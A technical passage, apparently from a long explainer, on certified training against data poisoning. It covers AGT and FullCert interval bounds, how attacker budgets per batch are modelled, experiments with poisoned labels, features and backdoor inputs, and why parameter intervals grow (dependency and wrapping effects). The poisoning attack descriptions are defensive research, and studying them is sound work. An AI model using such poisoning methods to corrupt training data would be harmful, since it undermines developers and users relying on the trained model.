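$$g_L = \frac{1}{b-n}\,\text{bottom}_{\,b-n}\{\delta_L^{(i)}\}, \qquad g_U = \frac{1}{b-n}\,\text{top}_{\,b-n}\{\delta_U^{(i)}\}$$

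where $\text{top}_k$ adds up the $k$ largest values and $\text{bottom}_k$ the $k$ smallest. AGT does this separately for every parameter.

Take a model with two parameters and a batch of four examples whose gradients are (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1), and allow one removal. In the first coordinate, the three largest values average $(2+3+6)/3 = 3.67$ and the three smallest average $(1+2+3)/3 = 2$. The second coordinate has the same four values, so both averages lie in $[2, 3.67]$. These are the averages that can really occur:

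| Removed example | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| none | (3, 3) |
| (1, 6) | (3.67, 2) |
| (2, 3) | (3.33, 3) |
| (3, 2) | (3, 3.33) |
| (6, 1) | (2, 3.67) |

Each end of each interval is exact, but no single removal gives 3.67 in both coordinates. To reach 3.67 in the first, the attacker has to remove (1, 6), which lowers the second to 2. The sum of the two coordinates is between 5.67 and 6.33 in every real case, but the box allows sums from 4 to 7.33. A network with a million parameters may have a different set of worst examples for each parameter, and the box allows for all of these worst cases at once.

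For **bounded change**, AGT computes a second gradient interval for each example, with its features and label as intervals too. Let $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}$ be the upper end of that interval. The difference $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)} - \delta_U^{(i)}$ is the most that poisoning example $i$ could add, and the rule assumes that the attacker picks the $n$ largest differences:

$$g_U = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} \delta_U^{(i)} + \text{top}_{\,n}\{\tilde\delta_U^{(i)} - \delta_U^{(i)}\}\right)$$

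We compute the lower end the same way. For the upper end, suppose that poisoning could raise the first coordinates above from 1, 2, 3 and 6 to at most 2, 6, 5 and 7. The largest increase is 4, so with $n=1$ the average is at most $(12+4)/4 = 4$.

**Substitution** needs a change to the training algorithm itself. An arbitrary new example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so there is no finite interval to compute. AGT therefore requires gradient clipping, which cuts every entry of every example's gradient to the range $[-\kappa, \kappa]$. A replacement can then contribute at most $\kappa$ in either direction:

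$$g_L = \frac{1}{b}\left(\text{bottom}_{\,b-n}\{\delta_L^{(i)}\} - n\kappa\right), \qquad g_U = \frac{1}{b}\left(\text{top}_{\,b-n}\{\delta_U^{(i)}\} + n\kappa\right)$$

where the $\delta$s are now bounds on clipped gradients. With $\kappa = 6$, clipping changes nothing in the four-example batch, and one substitution puts the average of the first coordinate in $[0, 4.25]$. With $\kappa = 3$, the interval shrinks to $[0.75, 2.75]$. But the clean average also falls, from 3 to 2.25, because clipping has cut an honest gradient from 6 to 3. So a developer pays for tighter guarantees with a distorted training signal, and has to train the real model with the same clipping for the certificate to apply.

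Clipping is common in private machine learning, where developers usually shrink the whole gradient vector to a maximum length. AGT clips each entry separately because that works better with intervals.

### The attacker's budget in each batch

These rules let the attacker alter $n$ examples in *every* batch. AGT allows this because tracking how much of a dataset-wide budget earlier batches have used would make the analysis much harder. The approach is sound but very conservative. An attacker limited to $n$ examples in the whole dataset might have all of them in one batch, so a certificate about the whole dataset holds only for $n$ examples in total, even though the analysis allows for many more.

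The gap is large in the household-power experiment below, whose dataset has about two million examples in roughly 200 batches of 10,000. With $n = 100$, the analysis covers an attacker who corrupts 100 examples in each batch, or about 20,000 in total, which is 1% of the data. If we don't know where the poisoned examples are, the guarantee covers only 100 of them, about 0.005% of the data. Antidote has the same problem in deeper trees.

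Sosnin and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases where the attacker doesn't control the order of the data. Random shuffling spreads the poisoned examples fairly evenly, so a statistical bound can limit how many are likely to land in any one batch. The guarantee is then much stronger, but holds only with high probability.

### A tighter forward pass, and the running time

AGT can also bound the forward pass with a version of CROWN, a 2018 algorithm for certifying trained networks. CROWN bounds the output above and below by linear functions of the input. It places one straight line above each ReLU and one below it, then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the output increases with that unit and the lower line where it decreases. Because the bounds remain formulas in the input, they preserve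 some dependencies that plain intervals lose. For the network in the first section that computes $-x$ and adds $x$, the terms cancel and CROWN gives exactly 0.

When weights are intervals, the coefficient of a unit may lie in an interval such as $[-0.1, 0.2]$. Its sign is then unknown, so neither line is the right choice, and Sosnin and colleagues use a constant bound for that unit instead. CROWN is therefore no longer guaranteed to give tighter bounds than plain intervals. The order of the multiplications also matters, because products of interval matrices, unlike ordinary matrix products, depend on how they are grouped, and CROWN works backwards from the output while plain intervals work forwards. On the household-power data, CROWN gave narrower boxes for deeper networks, but plain intervals sometimes gave narrower ones for shallow, wide networks. In the paper's other experiments, AGT runs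 both at every step and keeps the tighter bound for each value. The backward pass still uses plain intervals because linear bounds on the gradient of the loss were too loose.

The interval operations cost at most four times as much as ordinary ones, so the method scales with network size just as normal training does. CROWN is more expensive. For $m$ layers of $w$ units each, its cost per example grows as $m^2w^3$, compared with $mw^2$ for plain intervals. The measured times vary more than these figures suggest:

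| Training run | With bounds | Ordinary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert, Two-Moons, 100 epochs | 7.6 s | 0.5 s | 15 |
| FullCert, MNIST-1-7, one epoch | 2 s | 0.38 s | 5.3 |
| AGT, household power, one step | 0.25 s | 0.12 s | 2.1 |
| AGT, MNIST, one step | 1.6 s | 1.1 s | 1.5 |
| AGT, retinal scans, one step | 0.96 s | 0.10 s | 9.6 |
| AGT, steering, one step | 53 s | 42 s | 1.3 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Sosnin and colleagues describe the overhead as typically less than a factor of two. The MNIST and steering runs fit that description, but household power slightly exceeds it and the retinal scans far exceed it. Lorenz and colleagues attribute their higher ratios to BoundFlow, which is less optimised than PyTorch. In both cases the extra time is trivial compared with retraining on every possible dataset, so speed isn't what limits these methods.

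### Training from scratch with FullCert

Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on two small problems. Two-Moons has 1,000 artificial training points in two interleaving half circles. MNIST-1-7 contains the handwritten ones and sevens that Drews and colleagues used for decision trees. The networks had three layers and were trained in batches of 100 for at most 100 epochs. The attacker could change every feature of both the training examples and the test input, by up to 0.001 on Two-Moons and 0.0001 on MNIST-1-7.

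Starting from random weights, FullCert reached 75% certified accuracy on Two-Moons and 60% on MNIST-1-7. The MNIST-1-7 result is weak, since guessing between two classes gives 50% ordinary accuracy and ordinary networks solve the task almost perfectly. The radius of 0.0001 is also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, it is about a fortieth of the smallest difference that a standard 8-bit image can store. But the proof covers simultaneous changes to every pixel of nearly 10,000 images, which no earlier deterministic method could handle.

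The final certified accuracy was higher when FullCert started from a better model. The researchers first trained models on 100 examples that they assumed to be clean, stopped at various levels of accuracy, and then continued with FullCert on the full, possibly poisoned data. For the best starting models, though, certified accuracy ended about where it had begun, so most of it came from the trusted data. The researchers' convergence analysis, discussed in the next section, predicts that long training on intervals eventually diverges.

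They also varied the settings for two-layer networks on Two-Moons, without any pretraining. The radius made the biggest difference:

| Radius $\epsilon$ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, mean of 10 seeds | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% | 36.7% |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

At the larger radii, some random starting points worked and others failed completely, which is why the standard deviations are large. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, certified accuracy stayed between 71% and 75% for learning rates from 0.01 to 10, and between 70.5% and 72.5% for batch sizes from 50 to 1,000. It rose from 71.5% with 10 units per layer to 79% with 30, then dropped to 63% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the drop to over-approximation in larger models. This explanation is plausible, but the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds,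 so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

### Household power: what widens the bounds

In the first AGT experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units predicted household electricity use from 11 features. Training made a single pass through about two million examples in batches of 10,000, and AGT certified an upper and lower limit on the model's mean squared error after each step. The gap between the limits widened as Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker poison more examples or make larger changes to their features or labels. The limits remained informative even at $n = 10{,}000$, where the attacker could slightly alter every example in every batch.

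With the attack fixed at 100 examples per batch and a feature change of 0.01, wider and deeper networks had looser limits. With a higher learning rate, the model learned faster, but the limits also loosened faster. Larger batches gave tighter limits because 100 poisoned examples make up all of a batch of 100 but only 1% of a batch of 10,000. Batch size hardly mattered in FullCert because the attacker there alters the entire batch, whatever its size.

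The group also ran real attacks on this model. In one, they altered the features of 2,000 examples per batch to push two weights in a chosen direction. The poisoned weights stayed close to the clean ones, well inside the much larger boxes that bounded them. In another, they replaced examples with copies of a target input carrying random labels, to stop the model from learning the correct answer. The loss also stayed well within its bounds. These attacks were simple, and a better one might close some of the gap, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from weak attacks and how much from loose bounds.

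### Fine-tuning larger models

For larger networks, AGT starts from a pretrained model and certifies only the fine-tuning. In one experiment, a small convolutional network classifies scans from OCTMNIST, a collection of 97,477 retinal scans, as normal or abnormal. The researchers pretrained the network without the rarest abnormality, Drusen (deposits under the retina), using a procedure that makes a network less sensitive to small input changes. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained the final dense layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them Drusen scans that an attacker may have poisoned.

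If the certified accuracy falls below the pretrained model's accuracy, the developer has no guarantee that fine-tuning improved the model. With label flips alone, this happened at about 600 flips per batch, or 20% of the Drusen scans. With changes to the features alone, it happened at about 500 scans once the changes exceeded 0.02. Substitution gave weaker guarantees. The paper states that increasing $\kappa$ raises certified accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy, but the formula above implies the opposite, so the paper presumably means stronger clipping, which is a lower $\kappa$.

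Backdoor attacks were even harder to certify against. Even with no poisoning, certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change the test scan by 0.009. This drop comes from the change to the test input and the loose bounds on it, and a more precise method at test time could reduce it. In a separate test, randomly labelling Drusen scans as healthy lowered accuracy significantly, but it stayed above the certified minimum.

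The largest network is PilotNet, which predicts a steering angle from a camera image. It has several convolutional layers followed by dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. The researchers pretrained it on five videos from a self-driving dataset and fine-tuned the dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. An attacker may have shifted some of the steering angles recorded for the sixth video. Fine-tuning reduced the error on that video. The certified limit on the error rose with the number of poisoned labels, at a rate that depended strongly on the size of each shift.

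On MNIST with all ten digits, AGT certified a linear model against label flips. It did better than randomized smoothing, which gets its guarantee by adding noise to the labels, when the number of flips was small. Deep Partition Aggregation, an ensemble method, did better than AGT at every number of flips.

### Which changes are cheapest to certify, and other uses

The 2025 paper compares the threat models on one task, a logistic regression on 3,000 points in two half-moons. Removal had the tightest bounds, because its rule uses only gradients of examples in the batch. For feature and label changes, AGT has to allow for gradients that no existing example has. Substitution, which includes all the other changes, had the loosest bounds. In classification, each label flip widens the bounds a lot, because it moves the label all the way from 0 to 1. In a similar 2024 test with a neural network,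 five flips widened the bounds about as much as small feature changes to 200 examples.

Removal certificates also have a use outside security. Privacy law may require a company to delete a person's data, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model without it. If AGT has certified a prediction for up to $n$ removals, retraining without the removed data would not change that prediction. Sosnin and colleagues propose that a system could stay online while deletion requests accumulate, as long as there are fewer than $n$ requests and every prediction it gives is certified.

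Another use is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published output. The standard way to make a prediction private is to add enough random noise to hide the largest change that one person's data could cause on any dataset. For a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, that change is 1. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, add less noise where AGT proves a prediction stable. If no set of $n'$ substitutions can change the prediction, its "smooth sensitivity" is at most $e^{-\beta n'}$, where $\beta$ depends on how much privacy the developer wants. At $\beta = 1/3$, a prediction that is stable under 10 substitutions has a sensitivity of at most 0.036 instead of 1.

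They tested this on artificial clusters of points, the retinal scans, and 40,000 film reviews. The language model GPT-2 had converted each review into a list of 768 numbers, which a small network then classified. Accuracy stayed close to that of the noise-free model at privacy budgets up to ten times stricter than the standard method allowed.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies interval weights to a different problem. It bounds a model's performance over a whole box of weights, so any later update that stays inside the box is certified in advance.

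### What the larger demonstrations have in common

In the retinal and steering experiments, AGT covers the training of only the last few layers, and in the film-review experiment, only a small network on top of GPT-2's output. The certificates take the rest of each model as given, so they don't rule out changes that an attacker could have made to those parts by poisoning the pretraining data.

Training is also very short. These are the settings that the two AGT papers report:

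| Task | Part trained with bounds | Examples | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | whole network, 50 hidden units | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 |
| MNIST | linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | dense layers | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering | dense layers | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Film reviews | one hidden layer of 100 units | 40,000 | 100,000 | 3 |

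On MNIST a batch is the entire training set, so three epochs are three gradient steps. Each epoch on the film reviews is also a single step, because the batch size is larger than the dataset. The longest run in the table, on household power data, takes about 200 steps. FullCert's runs could last 1,000 steps or more, but its main experiments allowed changes of only a thousandth or less to each feature. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than developers would normally choose.

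## Why do the parameter bounds grow with every training step?

Training on intervals works only in short runs because the box of weights never gets narrower. Each update subtracts a gradient from a weight, and the gradient depends on that same weight. Interval subtraction treats the two as unrelated, so it has to allow for the highest possible weight together with the lowest possible gradient, and the lowest weight together with the highest gradient. If a weight's interval has radius $r_t$ (half its width) and the interval for its gradient has radius $s_t$, then

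$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \alpha\, s_t$$

Lorenz and colleagues derive this rule in their FullCert paper, and AGT updates its boxes in the same way. The rule holds for any network and any loss. A radius can't be negative, so the interval can only widen or stay the same, even when the batch is clean. In the tiny network of the previous section, $W_1$ had a radius of 0.12 after the poisoned step. The clean step added $0.1 \times 0.93$, raising it to 0.21.

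Ordinary training often narrows the gap between runs that started from different weights. Suppose one poisoned dataset has pushed a weight too high and another has pushed it too low. If both runs continue on the same clean data, the run with the higher weight usually gets the higher gradient, so the two weights move towards each other. The interval calculation doesn't capture this narrowing because it no longer matches each weight with its own gradient.

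### One weight

An example of our own, with a single weight, is simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is $(\theta-y)^2/2$, so the gradient is $\theta - y$. The true label is 0, but an attacker may have moved $y$ anywhere in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1:

$$\theta' = \theta - 0.1\,(\theta - y)$$

Suppose the weight's interval has reached $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The gradient then lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$, and the new interval is $[-0.12, 0.12]$. To reach 0.12, the weight would have to be both 0.1 in the first term of the update and −0.1 in the gradient. The highest value it can actually reach is $0.1 - 0.1\,(0.1 - 0.1) = 0.1$.

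The true radius follows $r' = 0.9r + 0.01$ and settles at 0.1. The interval radius follows $r' = 1.1r + 0.01$ and never settles:

| Steps | True radius | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1,378 |

The error is easy to remove in this example. Collecting the terms gives $\theta' = 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,y$, in which each variable appears once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) calls this error the dependency problem. The same error gave $[-1,1]$ for the network that computes $-x$ and adds $x$.

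A network's gradient is computed through many layers of products and ReLUs, so there is no short formula in which to collect terms by hand, but a solver can do something equivalent. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), a successor to FullCert, gives the whole update to an exact solver as one problem because the old parameter appears on both sides of the subtraction. But even calculating each update exactly doesn't stop the bounds from growing if the result has to be a box.

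### Eleven weights

To see why, take a linear model with 11 input features and half the squared error as its loss. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and any two features have a correlation of 0.5. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in weight $i$'s gradient when weight $j$ moves by one unit. For this model it has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. (This example is also our own.)

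With a learning rate of 0.1 and the terms already collected, a full-batch update is

$$\theta' = A\theta + b, \qquad A = I - 0.1H$$

where $b$ depends on the data but not on the weights. The matrix $A$ has 0.9 on the diagonal and −0.05 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks along particular directions, are 0.4 for the direction in which all the weights move together and 0.95 for every direction at right angles to that. All of them are below 1, so two training runs that start from different weights come closer together at every step on the same clean data.

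Now suppose that earlier poisoning has left each weight uncertain by 1 in either direction, and that all later data is clean. We can ignore $b$, which moves the box without changing its size. The first weight ends up highest if it starts at 1 and the other ten start at −1:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.05 = 1.4$$

The same holds for every other weight, so the smallest box that covers all the outcomes has a radius of 1.4. (If we didn't collect terms, the radius would be 1.6.) Each individual interval is still exact, since each weight can actually reach 1.4.

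The error appears in the second step. The starting point that took the first weight to 1.4 took the other ten to −0.5, and from there the first weight moves on to 1.51. But the box also contains the point where the first weight is 1.4 and the others are all −1.4. No starting point leads there, yet the analysis has to continue from it, and it leads to 1.96. The best possible box grows by a factor of 1.4 at every step:

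| Steps | Farthest a weight can really be | Radius of the best box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 28.9 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 20 million |
| 100 | 0.011 | $4 \times 10^{14}$ |

The true values rise a little at first because training squeezes the box of reachable weights much harder in one direction than in the others, which leaves its corners sticking out. The values then shrink towards zero. The first weight cannot be high when all the others are very low, but a list of 11 separate intervals cannot represent this constraint. MIBP-Cert also returns to a box after each update, so its bounds would grow by the same factor of 1.4 here.

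The Hessian shows when this happens. If all the intervals have the same radius and the learning rate is small enough, one step multiplies the radius for weight $i$ by

$$1 - \alpha\Big(H_{ii} - \sum_{j\neq i} |H_{ij}|\Big)$$

The interval shrinks only if the diagonal entry is larger than all the others in its row put together. With correlations of 0.5, the interval shrinks for two weights, keeps its width for three, and grows for four or more. A network has thousands or millions of weights, and I know of no reason to expect its Hessian to meet the condition.

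### The wrapping effect

Mathematicians met this problem long before anyone tried to certify a neural network, when they used intervals to solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over time. Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve them, computes the rate of change at the current value, multiplies it by a short time step and adds the result to that value. Gradient descent is Euler's method with the negative gradient as the rate of change. Sosnin and colleagues compare AGT with reachability analysis, the branch of this research that bounds all the states a system can reach.

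Ramon Moore developed interval methods for differential equations in the 1960s. In his direct method, the new interval is the old interval plus a term computed from the old interval. The update in FullCert and AGT has the same form. Neher and colleagues note that the intervals in Moore's method also get wider at every step as a result.

Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, considers the case where the equation has several variables and the possible solutions start in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Over time, the solutions fill some other region, which the next step has to enclose in another such rectangle. If the region is a rotating rectangle, the enclosing rectangles can grow without limit even though the region never changes size. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

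A rotating square shows how fast the bounds can grow. When a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it has sides $\sqrt 2$ times as long. Suppose we turn this larger square by another 45 degrees, enclose it in a new upright square, and repeat. After eight turns, the original square is back where it started, but the enclosing square has sides 16 times as long. Smaller turns cause more growth over a full rotation because there are more of them. As the angle approaches zero, the growth factor for a full rotation approaches $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535.

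Wrapping and dependency are separate sources of error, and Moore encountered both. To reduce the wrapping, Moore let the coordinate axes move along with the solution. At first this made the bounds grow even faster, because terms that should have cancelled no longer did once intervals replaced the variables. Moore had to cancel them by hand, separately for each equation. For a rotating system with two variables, the error bounds then grew by a factor of about 15 between times 3 and 9, compared with 420 without the moving axes.

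Another of Moore's test equations is $y' = -y$ with a time step of 0.1. One step of Euler's method multiplies $y$ by 0.9, as in the one-weight example on clean data. With the cancellations done by hand, Moore's interval after 100 steps was $[0.000040844,\ 0.000040876]$, which contains the true value of 0.000040860.

Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies repeated updates of the form $x' = Ax + b$, as in the eleven-weight example. The exact values converge if the largest eigenvalue of $A$, in absolute value, is below 1. The interval widths depend instead on $|A|$, the matrix of the absolute values of $A$'s entries, and diverge if its largest eigenvalue is above 1. These largest eigenvalues are 0.95 and 1.4 in the eleven-weight example, and 0.95 and 2.2 in Revol's main example, a digital filter with two variables. The filter's output settles near 14, but its interval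 is 117 wide after 10 steps and about $10^{33}$ wide after 100.

The signs of the entries in $A$ matter because they let errors cancel. If an entry is negative, an overestimate of one variable lowers another, which may correct an error there. When the variables are treated as independent intervals, each such correction could instead add to the error, so the errors always add up. Nedialkov and Jackson's *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods* therefore treats wrapping as a form of numerical instability and studies it through eigenvalues instead of geometry.

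Researchers have found ways to limit this growth when solving differential equations, but they are hard to transfer to networks. One is to replace the box with a slanted one that follows the solutions. According to Neher and colleagues, the plain version usually breaks down eventually because the slanted box becomes too thin to handle. Rudolf Lohner's version keeps the axes at right angles and is much more stable. But according to Revol, the number of operations it needs per step grows with the cube of the number of variables. For a network with a million weights, that is on the order of $10^{18}$ operations for one update. Just storing the directions of the axes would take $10^{12}$ numbers.

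Another remedy that Revol tests is to combine several steps into one before drawing a box. In the eleven-weight example, combining 12 steps is enough to make the resulting box slightly smaller than the starting one. Combining steps is easy when every step multiplies by the same known matrix, but in a network the matrix changes with the batch and with the weights, which are themselves uncertain. The reachable set can also bend, and then even a slanted box includes a lot of empty space. The section after next covers how richer sets and exact solvers can help with these problems.

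### FullCert's convergence analysis

Lorenz and colleagues ask when training on intervals can converge at all. They begin with a hypothetical exact certifier, whose set of weights contains only those that training could reach. It converges exactly when ordinary gradient descent converges on every dataset the attacker could have produced. A later section discusses whether real training is that stable. Any divergence beyond the exact certifier's comes from over-approximation.

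For that part they adapt a standard proof by Léon Bottou about ordinary training. The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weight and the optimum $\theta^*$:

$$h_t = (\theta_t - \theta^*)^2$$

A quantity like this, which is never negative and measures the distance to a target, is a Lyapunov sequence. If it goes to zero, training converges. Inserting the update rule and multiplying out the square gives

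$$h_{t+1} - h_t = -2\alpha_t\,(\theta_t - \theta^*)\,\nabla J(\theta_t) + \alpha_t^2\,\big(\nabla J(\theta_t)\big)^2$$

where $J$ is now the training loss. The second term comes from taking steps of finite length, and it stays under control if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate falls suitably. The first term does the work. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the gradient is positive to the right of the optimum and negative to the left. The product $(\theta_t - \theta^*)\nabla J(\theta_t)$ is therefore positive on both sides, and the minus sign in front makes the distance shrink.

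With intervals, $\theta_t$ becomes the set $\Theta_t$ and the optimum becomes the set $\Theta^*$, since each possible dataset may have its own optimum. As long as the two sets don't overlap, all the possible weights lie on the same side of the possible optima and the product is still positive. Once they overlap, the argument fails. In the one-weight example, the possible optima are the possible labels, $[-0.1, 0.1]$. If the weight lies in $[-0.05, 0.05]$, its distance from the optimum and its gradient both lie in $[-0.15, 0.15]$, and interval multiplication gives $[-0.0225, 0.0225]$. For any single dataset, the product is $(\theta - y)^2$, which can't be negative. The negative values come from combining the distance under one dataset with the gradient under another.

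If we start the same example at $\theta = 10$, the whole interval at first moves towards the optimum, although it widens along the way. The upper end moves by the *lowest* possible gradient, which is the lower end of the weight's interval minus 0.1. At step 23 the interval is $[0.09, 1.68]$. The lower end has dropped below 0.1, so that gradient is negative and the upper end rises from then on. It never gets below 1.68. This matches the claim by Lorenz and colleagues that the algorithm starts to diverge once the parameter interval contains the optimum.

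FullCert's analysis is a proof sketch for a simplified case. It assumes a convex loss with a single optimum and no other point where the gradient is zero, bounded gradients, a learning rate that decreases but stays above zero, and gradient descent on the full dataset instead of small batches. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and FullCert's experiments use batches of 100. The rule that radii add doesn't depend on these assumptions, so the simplification doesn't cause the growth.

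Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training for fewer steps gives more precise bounds, partly because less over-approximation accumulates and partly because an attacker has less influence on a model that trains less.

The other is that small steps help, because the weights can then get closer to the optimum before the interval grows wide enough to include it. I am less convinced by this one. A smaller learning rate slows the growth per step, but training then needs more steps to get equally close to the optimum. In the one-weight example with clean data, bringing the weight 100 times closer to the optimum takes 44 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and any uncertainty already in the weight grows by a factor of 66. At a learning rate of 0.01, it takes 459 steps and the uncertainty grows by a factor of 96. Small steps do slightly worse here, as small turns do for the rotating square.

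In FullCert's experiments on Two-Moons, certified accuracy was slightly higher at the larger learning rates. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to faster convergence, which leaves fewer steps for the over-approximations to accumulate.

### Four choices or thousands of updates

A decision tree of depth four reaches a prediction after at most four choices. FullCert's default settings allow up to 1,000 updates on Two-Moons and about 9,900 on MNIST-1-7, both of which are small problems. If each step widened the bounds by 0.1%, four steps would widen them by 0.4%, but 9,900 steps would make them about 20,000 times as wide.

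There is also a limit to how loose the bounds for a tree can get. The number of missing examples can't exceed the number of examples left, and the share of a class always lies between 0 and 1, so the worst result is the useless interval $[0,1]$. A network's weights have no such limit. If one training step produces an enormous interval for a weight, the forward pass of the next step multiplies it with the intervals of other weights.

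Weakening the attack does not postpone the problem for long. In the one-weight example, reducing the attacker's change to the label from 0.1 to 0.001 makes every radius 100 times smaller. At a growth rate of 10% per step, a radius grows by a factor of 100 in 49 steps.

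## What precision is lost inside a single training step?

A looser interval for a weight's gradient makes the box of weights grow faster. Interval arithmetic loses precision at several points in computing that gradient, and only some of these also occur in test-time verification.

### Uncertain weights times uncertain activations

When a verifier checks a trained network against altered test inputs, the weights are fixed. Under interval propagation, if the activations entering a layer have radius $r_z$, the layer's outputs have radius $|W|\,r_z$ (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*).

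During training on intervals, each weight has a centre $m_W$ and a radius $r_W$ of its own. Rump's rule for products of interval matrices, multiplied out, gives

$$r_{\hat z} = |m_W|\,r_z + r_W\,|m_z| + r_W\,r_z$$

Only the first term exists at test time, when the weights are fixed. Take a unit with 100 inputs, each somewhere in $[0.9, 1.1]$, and weights of size 0.1, each uncertain by $\pm 0.01$. The three terms are 1, 1 and 0.1, so the output's radius is about twice what it would be with fixed weights. The second term remains even if the training example is clean and the activations are known exactly, and it grows with the size of the activations and the number of inputs.

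Lorenz and colleagues say they use intervals in FullCert partly because this multiplication is easy for two intervals but not for two general polytopes.

### Forgetting that two values share an input

For a single layer, each output's interval is close to exact. The larger errors come from combining outputs that depend on the same inputs. Lorenz and colleagues show this in the MIBP-Cert paper with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in $[0,2]$. The two hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$, and the output is the second unit minus the first.

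Interval arithmetic puts the first unit in $[0,4]$ and the second in $[0,2]$, so it puts the output in $[-4,2]$. But the output can't reach 2, because the first unit would have to be 0, which requires $x_1 = 0$, and the second would have to be 2, which requires $x_1 = 2$. The output is $-2x_2$ if $x_1$ is the larger input and $-(x_1+x_2)$ otherwise. Neither can be positive, so the true range is $[-4,0]$.

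The example uses the hinge loss with a target of 1, whose derivative is −1 for outputs up to 1 and 0 above that. The true output never exceeds 1, so the true derivative is always −1, but the interval calculation gives $[-1,0]$. In this first step, the error doesn't change the bounds on the weight gradients, because both inputs can be 0.

With a small change to the example, the error carries over into the gradient. Suppose the inputs vary only between 0.5 and 1.5, and a constant 1.5 is added to the output. The true output range is now $[-1.5, 0.5]$, but the interval calculation gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$. The first hidden unit lies in $[1,3]$, so the true gradient for its outgoing weight lies in $[-3,-1]$. The interval calculation gives $[-3,0]$, which includes the possibility that the training example has no effect on the weight.

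*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes a network as a chain of simple operations, one of which copies a value $x$ into a pair $(x,x)$. When $x$ ranges over an interval, the possible pairs lie on the diagonal of a square, but interval arithmetic returns the whole square.

### The jump in the ReLU derivative

The ReLU never widens an interval in the forward pass. If a unit's value before the ReLU lies in $[-0.01, 0.01]$, its output lies in $[0, 0.01]$. The backward pass multiplies by the derivative of the ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If the gradient arriving at this unit is exactly 5, the product lies in $[0,5]$, even though the unit's value was uncertain by only 0.01. This makes the gradient uncertain for every weight leading into the unit, and for all earlier weights whose gradients depend on the unit.

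Some of this uncertainty is real, since an attacker who pushes the value below zero does switch off the gradient. The rest is over-approximation. The interval may include zero only because the bounds from earlier layers are loose, and there may be no dataset that switches off all the uncertain units together. Test-time verification avoids the problem because it doesn't need derivatives.

### Softmax and many classes

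Classifiers usually turn their scores $\hat y_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function and train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The probabilities and the derivative of the loss are

$$p_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp(\hat y_j - \hat y_i)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. This gives an exact interval for each class separately, but the intervals don't record that the probabilities add up to 1.

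Suppose every score lies in $[-1,1]$. With two classes, each probability lies in $[0.12, 0.88]$. With ten classes, each lies in $[0.015, 0.45]$, and the ten upper ends add up to 4.5, although the actual probabilities must add up to 1. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores by the last layer's weights and adds the products. If half of those weights are 1 and half are −1, the true result varies over a range of 1.52 for both two and ten classes. The computed interval is also 1.52 wide for two classes, but 4.36 wide for ten.

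Flipped labels make this worse, because a real flip changes only two entries of $y$, moving the 1 from one class to another, while AGT's bound lets every entry take any value between 0 and 1. Sosnin and colleagues note that the bounds are tighter if the attacker can flip labels only between certain classes, since the other entries then stay fixed. They report weaker guarantees for problems with many classes than for regression or two-class problems, and blame the loose bounds on this loss. Linear bounds don't help, because on the softmax they can be orders of magnitude looser than assuming only that each probability is between 0 and 1.

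FullCert's probability bounds use the same value for a class's own score throughout. The formula printed in the AGT paper lets that score be high in one term and low in another, so taken literally it can give a probability above 1. Wide intervals can also make the exponential function overflow, which happens in standard 32-bit arithmetic for inputs above 88. FullCert rearranges its formulas to avoid large exponentials.

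### Using the activations a second time

A weight's gradient is the product of the activation entering the weight and the derivative coming back from the layer above. Both depend on the same input and the same earlier weights. AGT bounds the forward pass first, then bounds the backward pass separately, using the activation intervals as if they were independent of everything else.

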